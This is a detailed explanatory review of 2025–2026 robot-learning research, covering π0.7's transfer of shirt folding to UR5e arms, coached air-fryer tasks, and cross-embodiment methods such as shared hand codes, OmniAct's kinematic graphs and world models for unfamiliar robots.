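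Robots with fingers can learn from the finger movements in the videos as well as the wrist movements. When Zheng and colleagues removed the finger labels and kept only the wrist movements, their robot did poorly on every task, often holding tools too weakly or closing its hand too soon. Finger labels may not be enough to teach finger control, though. In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept their robot data fixed and increased the human video from 1 to 100 per cent of a collection of about 1,850 hours. Errors in predicting where a real robot's wrists would move fell by about a fifth, but errors in wrist rotation and finger position did not fall consistently. The researchers tentatively attribute this to differences between human and robot bodies and to inaccurate hand tracking.

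The benefit for completed tasks was also small. In a simulated kitchen, the success rate of Yuan and colleagues' VLA rose from 38.3 to 43.8 per cent, or 13 more successes in 240 attempts, which could easily be due to chance. They had less than a tenth as much human video as the NVIDIA project, and they represented hands by fingertip positions, which Zheng and colleagues had found less reliable than joint angles. The two results may therefore not conflict.

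The evidence that robot pretraining lets models learn from human video still comes mainly from a few tasks and one company's robots, data and hand-tracking software. Li and colleagues' results fit this finding, since their small models often got worse when human data was added, but their experiments did not vary the robot pretraining. The two studies are also not fully independent, because Danfei Xu of the Georgia Institute of Technology co-wrote both papers, as well as the NVIDIA one. Physical Intelligence later trained another model, π0.7, partly on human video.

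None of these experiments shows whether a robot can learn a goal from someone whose method it cannot copy. Suppose a person in the videos always carries three spice bottles to the rack in one hand, but the robot's gripper can hold only one. A robot that had learned only the movement would try to pick up all three and drop them, while one that had learned the goal would carry them one at a time.

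## A robot that folds shirts with arms it never folded with

A robot that learns a task from a different body sometimes has to change the method. In April 2026, Physical Intelligence tested whether π0.7, a VLA that controls many kinds of robot, could do this. Its training data included recordings of the company's operators folding shirts by remote control, mostly with small, light arms. The researchers then had the model fold shirts with long, heavy industrial arms that had never folded laundry in training. It succeeded in about 80 per cent of attempts and gripped the cloth differently from the operators.

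π0.7 is a successor to π0.5, the model behind the egg and spice-bottle experiments. Physical Intelligence released π0.5 in April 2025 as a model that could clean up a kitchen or bedroom it had never encountered, and π0.6 followed later that year. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, compare the three models on many of the same tasks. The newest model has more varied data, a memory of recent images and a much richer prompt, so these comparisons can't show which change made it better.

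### The model and its prompt

The larger part of π0.7 is Gemma 3, an open vision-language model from Google with about four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). It receives the robot's joint positions and images from up to four cameras, including frames from the past few seconds. A smaller network of 860 million parameters, the action expert, uses Gemma's internal representation of these inputs to produce movements. It starts with random numbers and refines them in five steps into a sequence of 50 small movements, which lasts one second on most of the robots. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of these movements before switching to a newer sequence.

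Most earlier VLAs received only a short description of the task. The prompt for π0.7 can also describe how to do it:

| Part of the prompt | Example | Where it comes from when the robot is working |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Peel vegetables | The user |
| Subtask | Pick up the peeler | A person, or a second model called the high-level policy |
| Subgoal images | Pictures of the scene once the peeler is in the gripper | A world model |
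| Speed, quality and mistake labels | Quality 5 out of 5, no mistakes | The researchers' fixed settings |
| Control mode | Joint angles, or positions of the gripper | The researchers' choice for the task |

The labels let the model learn from poor demonstrations. A policy trained by imitation normally copies clumsy attempts along with good ones, so developers tend to discard the clumsy ones. The researchers kept them, labelled them as slow, poor or mistaken, and then always asked the model for fast work of the highest quality. They trained eight models on laundry data, with and without labels, using the best 30, 50 or 80 per cent of the demonstrations or all of them. Performance kept improving as worse demonstrations were added with labels, but without labels the extra data could make the model worse.

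A world model generates the subgoal images from the current camera images and the subtask. They show what the camera views should look like at the end of that subtask, so the policy only has to work out which movements lead from the present scene to the pictured one. The world model makes new images whenever the subtask changes, or after four seconds. It has 14 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as the policy, though the company calls it lightweight. Only a quarter of the training examples included subgoal images, and the researchers left out other parts of the prompt at random, so the policy can also work when these are missing.

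### Knowledge insulation

Gemma can recognise a shirt or an air fryer before any robot training. Training it to control a robot could damage this ability by changing the parameters that store it. The action expert adds to this risk because it starts with random parameters. Its early errors therefore contain little useful information, and corrections based on them could damage Gemma's existing abilities.

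Danny Driess and colleagues at the company introduced a method called knowledge insulation in 2025 to prevent this. It works as follows:

1. Gemma learns to predict robot actions as a series of discrete codes, in much the same way as it predicts words. It also keeps practising on other material, such as questions about images.
2. The action expert learns to turn Gemma's internal code into smooth movements.
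3. When the action expert makes an error, training corrects the action expert alone. The correction stops before it reaches Gemma.

The discrete codes serve only for training. When the robot is working, the action expert produces all its movements.

The insulation is partial, since Gemma still changes as it learns to predict the action codes. Those changes do less harm because the task resembles the text prediction Gemma was built for. None of the comparisons in the *π0.7* paper removes knowledge insulation, so they don't show how much of the new model's success depends on it.

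Well-preserved concepts are also not enough to control a robot. In an earlier project, Physical Intelligence fine-tuned π0.6 for a set of difficult household tasks, such as going through a self-closing door. The researchers also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model that had no robot pretraining. It completed none of the tasks and averaged 9 per cent progress. The Gemini models without gameplay training failed similarly, although they had no fine-tuning either.

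### Folding a shirt on a UR5e

The shirt test uses a pair of UR5e industrial arms. They are much longer and heavier than the arms in most of the folding data, and they are mounted at the sides of the table instead of along one edge. Both robots have parallel-jaw grippers, but the grippers and fingers have different shapes, and the UR5e's are fairly imprecise. Operators also find the UR5e arms hard to steer because their weight makes them slow to change direction.

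This pair of arms was among the rarest robots in the training data, but operators had used it for other tasks, such as putting a pouch in a backpack and nesting plastic food containers. As with the robot in the kitchen, the training data included the arms and shirt folding separately, but never together. A success is evidence that the model can combine a known body with a known task, but not that it could control arms that were absent from its training data.

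Each attempt began with a T-shirt lying flat on the table. The robot earned one point for each of three folds that brought the edge within five inches of the right place, and up to three more points for the quality of the result. Only a full score of six counted as a success.

For comparison, the researchers recruited ten of the company's most experienced operators, who averaged 375 hours of practice across all its robots. They knew the small arms well but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e arms. Each made three attempts without a warm-up, under the same time limit as the model.

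| | π0.7 with subgoal images | Expert operators |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 80% | 80.6% |
| Average share of the points | 85.6% | 90.9% |

These figures are less precise than they look. Ten people making three attempts each gives 30 trials, and 80.6 per cent of 30 is not a whole number, so either the count or the percentage must be slightly off. The paper doesn't state how many attempts the robot made. If the robot also made 30, then 80 per cent means 24 successes. The 95 per cent confidence interval would then run from about 63 to 90 per cent, so the robot could be considerably better or worse than the operators.

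The operators also scored higher when they failed, earning about 53 per cent of the points, compared with about 28 per cent for the robot. These figures follow from the averages, because a success always earns every point. The robot probably tended to go wrong at an early fold, while the operators often got halfway or ended with an untidy shirt.

The comparison shows that people who know how to fold, and know the other robot well, find these arms difficult at first. But the operators would presumably improve with practice, so their scores are an easy standard in the long run, like those of the first-time players in the SIMA 2 tests. The scores measure how well the operators could steer heavy arms from a distance, which is far harder than folding a shirt by hand.

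### A different way to grip the cloth

With the small arms, operators often tilted the gripper and pressed the fabric against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e arms, π0.7 lowered the gripper vertically, which suits the way those arms are mounted. To put shirts into a grocery bag, operators of the small robot had held the bag open with one arm and inserted the shirt with the other. When π0.7 controlled a single UR5e arm, it picked up each shirt and dropped it in from above.

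The researchers describe these as strategies that the model discovered, and they are good evidence that it does more than copy movements from one robot to another. But the model may have combined familiar parts without inventing anything, taking the goal from one robot's data and the grip from the other's, which would still be useful. Picking things up from above is an ordinary way to use a large arm, and the recordings of UR5e arms doing other jobs presumably contain many such grasps.

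The subgoal images may also have helped the policy adapt to the new arms. The 80 per cent figure comes from the version with images, and the researchers report that adding them improved folding significantly. A generated image shows the UR5e gripper holding the cloth in a plausible way, so the policy does not have to infer a suitable grip for that body.

π0.7's advantage over earlier models grew as the robots became less alike:

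| Task | Robot in the training data | Robot in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | Several kinds | Small two-armed robot | π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7 all did well |
| Putting a pouch in a backpack, nesting containers | Two UR5e arms | Small two-armed robot | π0.5 did very poorly on tasks of this kind; π0.6 and π0.7 did well |
| Putting shirts in a bag | Small two-armed robot | One UR5e arm | π0.7 did much better than the other two |

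The researchers used joint angles to control the robot in these tests because they had tried both joint angles and gripper position with their earlier models and found no clear difference. Control by gripper position might seem likely to transfer more easily, because "move the gripper ten centimetres left" means the same on any arm, while a given set of joint angles does not.

### Doing the opposite of what the data show

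A robot that has always put plates in one place may keep doing so whatever it is told. The researchers therefore designed two tasks in which following habit would be wrong. In the training data, robots cleared tables by putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. One task reversed this, instructing the robot to put seven dishes and utensils in the bin and five pieces of rubbish in the tub. A robot that ignored the instruction would score zero out of 12, which makes this a stricter test than sorting eggs. Everything else was familiar, including the objects, the grasps and the two containers.

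π0.7 did much better at this than π0.5 and π0.6, which often fell back on habit. That is strong evidence that its instructions affect where things go, and that it hasn't simply linked each type of object to one container.

The other task was to move a plate of frozen food from a microwave to a fridge, but the company had only collected data of robots moving food the opposite way. The subgoal images were critical here. The world model had trained on a great many ordinary images before any robot data, so it could generate an image of a plate back in the fridge even though the robot data never showed that sequence. The policy then had to reach the scene in the image. On this task, much of the ability to overcome the habit of moving food to the microwave therefore came from the world model, and the policy alone was more limited by its training data.

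Some parts of the reversed sequence may have been familiar, since one of the paper's example prompts is for taking a plate of food out of a microwave and putting it on a table. The model still had to put the steps in a new order, with a new destination.

The researchers also tested unusual descriptions of objects. All three models could pick up a spoon when asked for a spoon. When asked for the object someone would use to eat soup, π0.7 did significantly better, and better still with subgoal images. The grasp is the same in both cases, so the difference lies in recognising which object the instruction refers to.

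### Loading an air fryer with and without a coach

In the best-known demonstration of π0.7, a robot tries to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, an appliance with a basket that slides out like a drawer. The researchers had not collected any demonstrations of the task. When given only the overall instruction, the robot made some false starts and completed only part of the task, according to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), a post that accompanied the paper.

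A person then watched the robot and coached it with one short instruction at a time: grasp the handle, open the air fryer, pick up the sweet potato, put it in, close the air fryer. The robot did much better with coaching. Coaching also worked for tipping food out of the air fryer and for toasting a bagel, which involves seven scored steps, from opening the toaster oven to putting the toast on a plate. π0.5 and π0.6 did very poorly on the same tasks even with coaching. Coaching therefore worked only when a model could connect each instruction to the right object and movement.

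In an early experiment with the air fryer, the robot's success rate rose from 5 to 95 per cent after the team spent about half an hour improving how it explained the task, according to a researcher at the company cited in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain can figure out tasks…*. She did not say how many trials the team ran. If the figures are roughly right, the robot could already make the necessary movements when it was failing, and better instructions let it use them. The figures would also mean that a coached score depends on how much effort people have put into finding instructions that work.

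With coaching, the robot doesn't need to know the order of the steps or when to move on. The coach can see, for example, that the basket is open and it is time to fetch the sweet potato. The coached results show that π0.7 has the skills for each step and can match them to instructions in an unfamiliar kitchen. They don't show that it knows when each skill is needed, and the uncoached attempt suggests that it often doesn't. Sergey Levine, one of the company's founders, similarly told BusinessGhana that users can't just ask the robot to make toast, but that it tends to work well if they talk it through the toaster's parts and buttons.

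Knowing when to move on to the next step may be harder for a robot to learn than knowing what the steps are. Gemma can probably list the steps for using an air fryer, since many web pages describe them. Judging from a camera image that a step is finished takes more than knowing the list, and one version of the spice-rack model failed at it. The researchers could find out which kind of knowledge π0.7 lacks by giving it the full list of steps at the start and letting it decide when to move from one to the next.

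The missing knowledge was fairly easy to teach. The team trained the high-level policy, which looks at the scene and writes the next subtask, on the instructions from several coaching sessions. The robot then did the air fryer task and four others without a coach, about as well as it had with one. Nobody had to steer the arms through the new tasks to collect this training data. The policy that controls the movements could already produce the ones these tasks needed, and people taught the system when to use them through spoken instructions.

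### Whether the air fryer task was new

After a long search of the training data, Physical Intelligence found two episodes in which a robot in someone's home pushed an air fryer's basket closed. It also found related footage in DROID, a public collection of recordings of the Franka robot arm. The company described these episodes as quite different from what its own robot did in the test, and suggested that π0.7 had combined pieces of them with knowledge from the web.

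The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* questions this. In the DROID footage, the Franka arm opens an air fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is most of the task, with a bottle in place of the sweet potato. The article compares the problem to data contamination in language models, where a test question also appears in the training text and a correct answer may come partly from recall.

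The researchers concede in their paper that it is hard to establish which tasks are truly unseen in so large a dataset, because related behaviour may appear under another label or as part of another job. They argue that "remixing" familiar behaviour is the essence of compositional generalisation, the ability to combine known parts in new ways. They add that the practical result is similar whether a behaviour is truly new or a new combination, since a user can ask for a task without first collecting data for it.

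The reply works well against a critic who demands behaviour with no precedent. By that standard, even Hill's simulated agent did not generalise when it lifted a new object. But The Decoder's objection is different. If one recording already shows a robot opening the basket and putting something in, the model doesn't have to combine the two steps itself. It has to repeat the sequence with a new object, in a new kitchen and with another robot. That is a substantial achievement, especially from so few examples, but most of it is transfer between bodies and scenes. It is weak evidence that the model can put together a sequence of steps nobody has shown it.

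The difference also matters in practice, because a robot that depends on training examples close to the new task will fail on appliances that resemble nothing in its data, and users won't be able to tell in advance which ones those are. The company could measure this dependence by removing the air fryer episodes, retraining the model and repeating the test, though that would be expensive for a single appliance. A cheaper test would use a container with a purpose-built mechanism, such as a lid that has to slide sideways before it lifts. The robot would already have learned to slide and lift things, but no recording would show the two movements together on such an object.

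One experiment in the paper comes fairly close to testing what varied data contribute. The researchers trained one version of the model without the 20 per cent of the robot data that had the most diverse tasks, and another without a random 20 per cent. They tested both on short tasks for which they had collected no data, such as wiping headphones or spinning a desk fan. The model trained without the most diverse data did significantly worse, although both had the same amount of data. This comparison separates the diversity of robot data from its quantity, which Kareer and colleagues could not do. It doesn't settle the dispute about novelty, because rare episodes that closely resemble a test would probably be in the most diverse part of the data.

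The researchers report that success rates are often above 90 per cent on familiar tasks, and between 60 and 80 per cent on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot. The drop suggests the tests were harder than ordinary practice, but it doesn't show whether they were new combinations or close copies of earlier ones, since repeating a known task with a different robot is also harder.

The shirt test is less open to the same doubt. To rule out folding on UR5e arms, the researchers mainly needed to know which robot made each recording and whether it was handling laundry. Finding every episode that resembles loading an air fryer is harder, because it means searching a huge number of recordings for something that may have no useful label.

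## One policy for many different robot bodies

π0.7 had already controlled the UR5e arms in other tasks before it folded shirts with them. The owner of a newly designed robot has no such recordings. Its arm may be longer than any in the training data, have an extra joint or end in a hand with fingers, so a policy that can pick up a mug with other robots may fail with this one.

The Open X-Embodiment project, the best-known early attempt to learn from many robots, pooled recordings from many kinds of robot in 2023 and used them to train a family of models called RT-X. Some skills transferred between robots. But Sridhar, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* that training on pooled data often gives results little better than training on data from the target robot alone. They think the main reason is that robots differ in their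 camera views and in how they move when given the same command.

Researchers have tried to solve this by giving all robots a common action space, by learning a shared code for their actions, and by giving the policy a description of the body it controls.

### Controlling the gripper instead of the joints

The common action space is usually the position of the gripper. The policy outputs a movement such as "six centimetres forward, then turn 45 degrees", and software written for each robot calculates the joint angles that produce it. This calculation is called inverse kinematics.

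In October 2026, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs are Native Action Models*, tested how well a policy of this kind transfers from one arm to another. Their method lets an ordinary vision-language model control a robot by writing text:

1. Software draws three axes onto the picture from a camera on the robot's wrist. The axes start at the gripper's working point and show which way each direction runs.
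2. A depth sensor measures how far the nearest surface is in the direction the gripper is facing.
3. The model writes a direction and a distance in centimetres, an axis and an angle in degrees, and how far to open the gripper.
4. Software converts this into a target for the particular robot and calculates the joint angles.

The last step uses two formulas:

Δ*p*_base = *R* Δ*p*_gripper and *q*\* = IK(*T*\*, *q*).

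The first uses the gripper's current orientation *R* to express the model's output movement, Δ*p*_gripper, in the coordinates of the robot's base. The second, the inverse kinematics, starts from the current joint angles *q* and finds angles *q*\* that put the gripper in the target position and orientation *T*\*.

Without any robot training, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded in 79.4 per cent of attempts at six simple tasks. It could usually grasp a cucumber or close a laptop, but it folded a towel only a third of the time. When the researchers removed either the axes or the distance measurement, it failed every attempt. Ordinary vision-language models may therefore have failed to control robots in earlier tests partly because they lacked information about what the numbers in an action mean.

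To test transfer, the researchers fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from a six-joint UR3 arm and then ran it on a seven-joint Flexiv arm.

| Task | UR3 | Flexiv |
|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt in half | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Open a laptop | 60.0% | 56.7% |
| Put a ring on a peg | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| Hang a cup on a peg | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| Open a drawer and put a Rubik's Cube in it | 76.7% | 73.3% |
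| Put grapes in a drawer and close it | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Average | 63.9% | 62.2% |

The policy succeeded almost as often after the arm changed. These percentages are consistent with 30 attempts per task, which would mean the averages differ by only three successes in 180.

But this was an easy test. The policy output gripper movements and each arm's own software calculated the joint angles, so the policy did not have to handle the difference between the arms. The researchers also kept the scenes the same and gave the policy only the view from the wrist camera, which shows little of the arm. A seventh joint usually gives an arm more ways to put its gripper in a given position, so few of the movements that worked on the UR3 would have been impossible on the seven-joint arm.

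Moving to a shorter arm, or one with fewer joints, would be harder. If the arm can't reach the position the policy outputs, the inverse kinematics has no solution, and the policy has no information about the arm that would help it choose another approach. Control by gripper position had shown no clear advantage in Physical Intelligence's earlier models, so a common action space may not be enough by itself.

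Sridhar and colleagues tested a change of gripper as well as a change of arm. In simulated kitchens, they pretrained policies on three robots and then added 50 demonstrations per task from a new one. All the robots shared an action space and a controller. They tested one new robot, a Panda arm, with a gripper from the pretraining data and with its own gripper, which was not in that data. With the familiar gripper, the best of these policies often matched or beat policies pretrained on the Panda itself, but they had over three times as many pretraining demonstrations. With the unfamiliar gripper, they fell well behind. Since the arm was the same, the gripper must have made the difference, either because it looked different or because it had to grasp objects differently.

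Besides actions, those policies learned to predict the objects' positions, a description of the next movement in words, and the gripper's path across the camera image. Predicting the gripper's path helped most. The path looks similar for any robot doing the same task, so it can link recordings whose actions and images differ. On two real robots, pretraining on simulated data from other robots improved progress on the tasks by only 7 per cent without these extra predictions, and adding them improved it by a further 28 per cent.

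### A shared code for robot hands

Gripper position doesn't specify what each finger should do, so it isn't enough to control a robot hand. In *Cross-Hand Latent Representation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) instead trained networks to represent the postures of four hands in a common code. Three of the hands have five fingers and one has four, and their joints also move differently.

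Each hand has an encoder, a small network that turns its joint positions into the shared code, and a decoder that turns the code back into joint positions. The researchers trained all of these on random postures, without any demonstrations. They encoded a posture of one hand, decoded it on all four, and reduced two kinds of error. One was the difference between the original posture and the posture decoded on the same hand. The other was the difference between how the thumb and fingers were placed on the original hand and on each of the others. For the thumb and one finger, this second error is

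*w* [λ₁(*d*ₛ − *d*ₜ)² + λ₂(1 − cos θ)].

*d*ₛ and *d*ₜ are the distances from thumb to fingertip on the source and target hands, and θ is the angle between the thumb-to-fingertip directions on the two hands. The weight *w* is larger when the fingertips are close together, so pinches count most in training. λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative weights of distance and direction. A further term keeps small changes in the code from causing large changes in posture. Training without the errors that compare hands let each hand reproduce its own postures more accurately, but it raised the error in pinch direction on other hands from about 12 degrees to about 63.

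The researchers then collected 2,000 demonstrations by remote control, 50 for each of ten tasks with each hand. They fine-tuned a version of π0, the forerunner of π0.5, to predict the shared code instead of joint positions. For comparison, they trained π0 on the same demonstrations with joint positions. Averaged over all hands and tasks, the success rate was 72 per cent with the shared code and 32 per cent without it. Rates for individual hands ranged from 68 to 78 per cent with the shared code and from 27 to 37 per cent without it. The rise from 55 to 90 per cent quoted in the paper's text compares averages for a single task, pushing two cans together.

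All four hands appeared in training, so this shows that a shared code helps a policy learn from several hands at once. In another test, the researchers left out some tasks for each hand but kept them for other hands. They compared the shared-code policy with one trained only on the X-Hand, using software to convert that policy's movements to fit the other hands. The shared-code policy did at least as well on every left-out task. However, it had trained on the target hand doing other tasks and the X-Hand policy had not, so the code may not account for the whole advantage.

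None of these tests used a new hand. Adding one should be fairly easy, since training its encoder and decoder requires only a model of its joints and a person to match its fingers to those of the other hands. It would be useful to train the policy on three of the hands and test it on the fourth. The code would probably work less well for a hand that does not pinch, because training matched the position of the thumb relative to the fingers across hands.

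### Describing the body to the policy

Another approach is to give the policy a description of its body. In the Qwen Team's *Qwen-VLA* (2026), each training example begins with a short text that names the robot and gives its number of arms, whether it has a waist or a mobile base, and how often it receives commands. The text omits the arm's length and the positions of its joints. A policy can learn what a robot's name implies from examples of that robot, but it would learn very little from the name of a new one.

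Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniAct*, published in November, describe the body by its geometry. Their policy receives a kinematic graph, a kind of skeleton of the robot. Each joint is a node in the graph, as are the gripper's fingertips and its working point. A joint's node contains:

- its position in three dimensions, relative to the camera
- the axis around which it turns or along which it slides
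- which of these two kinds of movement it makes
- its present position, measured from the middle of its range

The network also receives the number of links between each pair of nodes, so it can tell how the joints connect.

Earlier policies also received descriptions of a robot's joints, but often no information about where the robot was relative to its surroundings. OmniAct gives joint positions in the camera's coordinates. If the camera shows a mug to the right of the arm, the graph places the elbow and wrist in the same coordinate system as the mug, so the policy can learn which movements would bring the gripper to the mug.

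Arms have different numbers of joints, so the network has 12 slots for nodes. It fills them from the end, so the gripper always occupies the last slots and an arm with few joints leaves the first ones empty. The network outputs how far each joint should move and a movement for the gripper as a whole, and the robot's controller uses both.

### Generating the arms

A policy trained on only a few arms has little chance to learn how an arm's shape should affect its movements. Fan and colleagues therefore generated arms at random, varying the number, type and stiffness of the joints, the length and weight of the segments, and the arm's appearance. Only about four in a thousand were usable, because about 84 per cent collided with themselves and 97.5 per cent of the rest could not reach a set of typical grasping positions.

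The paper's final collection contains 800,196 simulated arms, although the paper refers to a million. It includes slightly more than a million demonstrations, usually one per arm. A planner generated them without human help by moving each arm step by step towards the object, using only movements the arm could make, and the researchers kept the successful attempts. The tasks were picking up and placing objects, and opening and closing things.

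The planner chose each grasp angle at random from those the arm could manage, rather than making every arm use the same grasp. An arm might approach an object from above in one demonstration and from the side in another.

The researchers held out some arms and some scenes, and trained the policy only on demonstrations that included none of them. They then tested it on 2,000 episodes in which both the arm and the scene were new. They also tested it on two real arms without further training. One was a Franka, which the policies designed for real robots had trained on. The other was an OpenYAM, a short, light arm with a type of gripper none of the policies had trained with. Each policy tried 20 times with each arm to pick up an object and put it somewhere else.

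| Policy | Trained on the generated arms | Given the kinematic graph | New simulated arms and scenes | Real Franka | Real OpenYAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniAct | Yes | Yes | 63.0% | 14 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| UMI, all cameras | Yes | No | 57.9% | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| UMI, one camera | Yes | No | 21.1% | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| π0.5 | No | No | 17.8% | 13 of 20 | Failed or unsafe every time |
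| MolmoAct2 | No | No | 14.7% | 14 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

UMI is an earlier method for transferring skills between robots. Fan and colleagues retrained it on their own simulated data. For MolmoAct2, another VLA, they used the version best suited to each real arm.

### What the graph contributed

The large gap between OmniAct and π0.5 is only weak evidence that the kinematic graph helps. π0.5 had no training on the generated arms, but it also succeeded in only 28.2 per cent of episodes on a simulated Franka, the robot this version had trained on. Much of its difficulty must therefore have come from the simulated scenes and tasks. OmniAct succeeded in 69.1 per cent of episodes in the same test, without having trained on a Franka.

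UMI with all cameras is a much better comparison, because it had the same training data as OmniAct but no graph. OmniAct's success rate was 5.1 percentage points higher, a fairly small lead, but too large to be chance over 2,000 episodes. The graph helped most when the robot had to put an object somewhere, and made almost no difference when it had to open something. The cameras mattered far more than the graph. When the researchers also removed the external views and left only the wrist camera, success fell by another 36.8 points. A policy can apparently work out a good deal about its body from camera views of it.

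The effect is larger on the real arms. On the Franka, the difference between 14 successes and 11 could easily be chance. On the OpenYAM, the policy with the graph succeeded 13 times and the one without it never did. By the researchers' measure, the Franka is closer to its nearest generated training arm than most of the generated arms are to each other, while the OpenYAM is farther from its nearest than about 99 per cent of them are. The researchers suggest that training on many bodies is enough for arms that resemble those bodies, and that the graph becomes important for unusual ones.

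This is a plausible reading, but it depends heavily on one arm. The OpenYAM differed from the generated arms in several ways at once, including reach, weight and gripper. The researchers could check their explanation with existing results by sorting the 2,000 simulated episodes according to how unusual the arm was. If they are right, OmniAct's lead over UMI should grow steadily as the arms become more unusual.

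The comparison with MolmoAct2 on the OpenYAM is less informative because the setup was partly new to that model too. It had trained on a pair of YAM arms with a different gripper.

Fan and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI with no special training on these arms. It succeeded in 41.1 per cent of episodes on three types of task, compared with 64.7 per cent for OmniAct. When allowed twice as many steps, it reached 54.8 per cent, because it kept trying different solutions. GPT-6 Astra's percentages are consistent with a sample of only 73 episodes, so they are imprecise. Still, a model that can reason about its failures evidently makes up for some of its lack of practice with a body.

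### How many bodies a policy needs

To see how much the number of bodies mattered, the researchers trained the same network on smaller shares of the collection:

| Share of the generated arms | Success on new arms and scenes |
|---|---|
| One eighth (about 100,000) | 36.2% |
| One half (about 400,000) | 56.5% |
| All | 63.0% |

Each doubling of the number of arms, from an eighth to half of the total, added about ten points. The last doubling added 6.5, so the benefit seems to be shrinking, although three data points are too few to say where it would level off.

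In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), Bo Ai and colleagues had studied how transfer grows with the number of training bodies, but for robots that move around rather than handle objects. Fan and colleagues describe earlier work of this kind as covering hundreds of bodies. Handling objects may require more variety, since an arm has to suit the object as well as the ground it stands on.

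As in the egg-sorting experiments, the effects of variety and quantity are hard to separate. A policy trained on fewer arms also had fewer demonstrations to learn from, because nearly every arm has only one or two. Training a policy on 100,000 arms with eight times as many demonstrations each would show whether the variety of bodies matters apart from the number of demonstrations.

### Different grasps for different bodies

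If a policy has learned what its body can do, it should sometimes do the same task differently with a different body. Fan and colleagues looked for this by comparing the OpenYAM with another real arm, the Lite6, which has a limited reach. When an object was close, the policy picked it up from above with either arm. When the object was at the edge of the Lite6's reach, the Lite6 approached from the side, with its gripper at only about 20 degrees to the table. The OpenYAM could reach the same spot easily and still picked the object up from above.

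The policy also took advantage of the long final segment that only the OpenYAM has. When an object was near its destination, the policy sometimes swung the gripper round instead of lifting the object and lowering it again.

With a single arm, the policy adapted its grasp to the object. The OpenYAM picked up a cube from above but turned its wrist to pick up a knife from the side, because the blade lay flat on the table.

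These examples fit the mastery view well, since how the policy picks something up depends on what its arm can reach. They also resemble π0.7's change of grip on the UR5e arms. But they are a handful of observed grasps, and the researchers did not count how often each arm used each approach. They say the swinging movement is probably a side effect of how they generated the demonstrations, which allowed the gripper to turn between stages of a task.

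It is also unclear whether the policy gets its information about reach from the graph or from the cameras, which also show the arm. One could test this by pairing the OpenYAM's camera images with a graph altered to describe a shorter arm. If the policy then approached distant objects from the side, the graph would be influencing its choice of grasp. Repeating the test in simulation with thousands of arms would also provide the missing counts.

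### World models and unfamiliar robots

π0.7 folded shirts better on the UR5e arms when a world model gave it pictures of what to aim for. On a completely new robot, a world model would have to draw a body it had never seen. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *XEWorld*, a study from August, tested whether world models can do this.

They used five simulated two-armed robots and 25 tasks. For each task, the objects, lighting and camera were the same for every robot, so only the body changed. They trained their main model on three of the robots, then had it predict the video from the opening image and the planned movements of a Franka or Piper robot.

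| | Training robots | Piper | Franka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual error (lower is better) | 0.056 | 0.097 | 0.180 |
| Overlap between the predicted and true shape of the robot | 0.817 | 0.773 | 0.667 |
| Share of points on the robot in roughly the right place | 0.596 | 0.593 | 0.456 |

Three other world models also did worse on both new robots. The predicted Piper looked worse than the familiar robots, but it moved almost as accurately.

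The way the researchers represented actions made a large difference. When they gave the model joint angles, it often showed an unfamiliar robot warping or dissolving as it moved. When they gave it the path each part of the robot would take across the image, the visual error fell by 29 per cent for the Franka and 57 per cent for the Piper. OmniAct's graph and the axes that Yi and colleagues drew on their camera pictures also tie the numbers that describe a robot's body to the camera image, which seems to make those numbers more useful on a new robot.

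Showing the model pictures of the new robot helped less. One picture reduced the error in the area around the robot by 7 or 8 per cent, and nine pictures were hardly better than one. Providing an image of the robot in the correct posture for every frame roughly halved this error, but those images supply much of what the model is supposed to predict.

Training on the new robot, the Franka, worked better. One demonstration per task cut the overall visual error by about 30 per cent. But this training also raised the model's error on the UR5, one of its original robots, by 69 per cent.

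Chen and colleagues then asked whether one can predict which robots will be difficult. They held out each of the five robots in turn and measured how much it differed from the other four in appearance and in the space its arms could reach. Error correlated with the difference in appearance at 0.81 and with the difference in reach at 0.55. They conclude that these models match visual patterns and do not understand how robots move.

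Five robots are too few to establish this. With a sample that small, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant by the usual test, and neither does. The error measure also favours this conclusion because it compares how images look, so a robot of an unfamiliar colour could score badly even if the model predicted its movements correctly. Appearance may well matter more than reach for a model that has to generate images of the robot, but the failure of UMI on the OpenYAM suggests that physical differences also matter for a policy that has to control one.

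### Adapting to a new robot with a few hours of data

A policy that doesn't work on a new robot immediately can still be useful if a small amount of data is enough to adapt it. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) describes VLAct, a model that combines the actions of different robots only where they mean the same thing. For example, it shares the opening and closing of the gripper across robots but keeps joints separate if they have no counterpart on another robot. On a simulated humanoid that was absent from its pretraining, VLAct succeeded 49.5 per cent of the time after training on a fifth of the available demonstrations. NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.6 scored 47.6 per cent with all of them.

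In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced Gemini Robotics 2, a family of models for arms and humanoids. The family includes On-Device 2, a small version that runs on the robot itself. The company says this version can adapt to a completely new body with a few hours of data, which the product page, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, gives as fewer than 200 examples. The company has since released a successor to the main model, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents as its most capable VLA.

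A chart from Google DeepMind (2026) shows how success on two new robots rose with the hours of data per task:

| Robot | On-Device 2, least data → most data | On-Device 1, least data → most data |
|---|---|---|
| SO101 | 6.7% → 53.3% | 0.0% → 6.7% |
| Dexmate | 24.4% → 75.6% | 13.3% → 33.3% |

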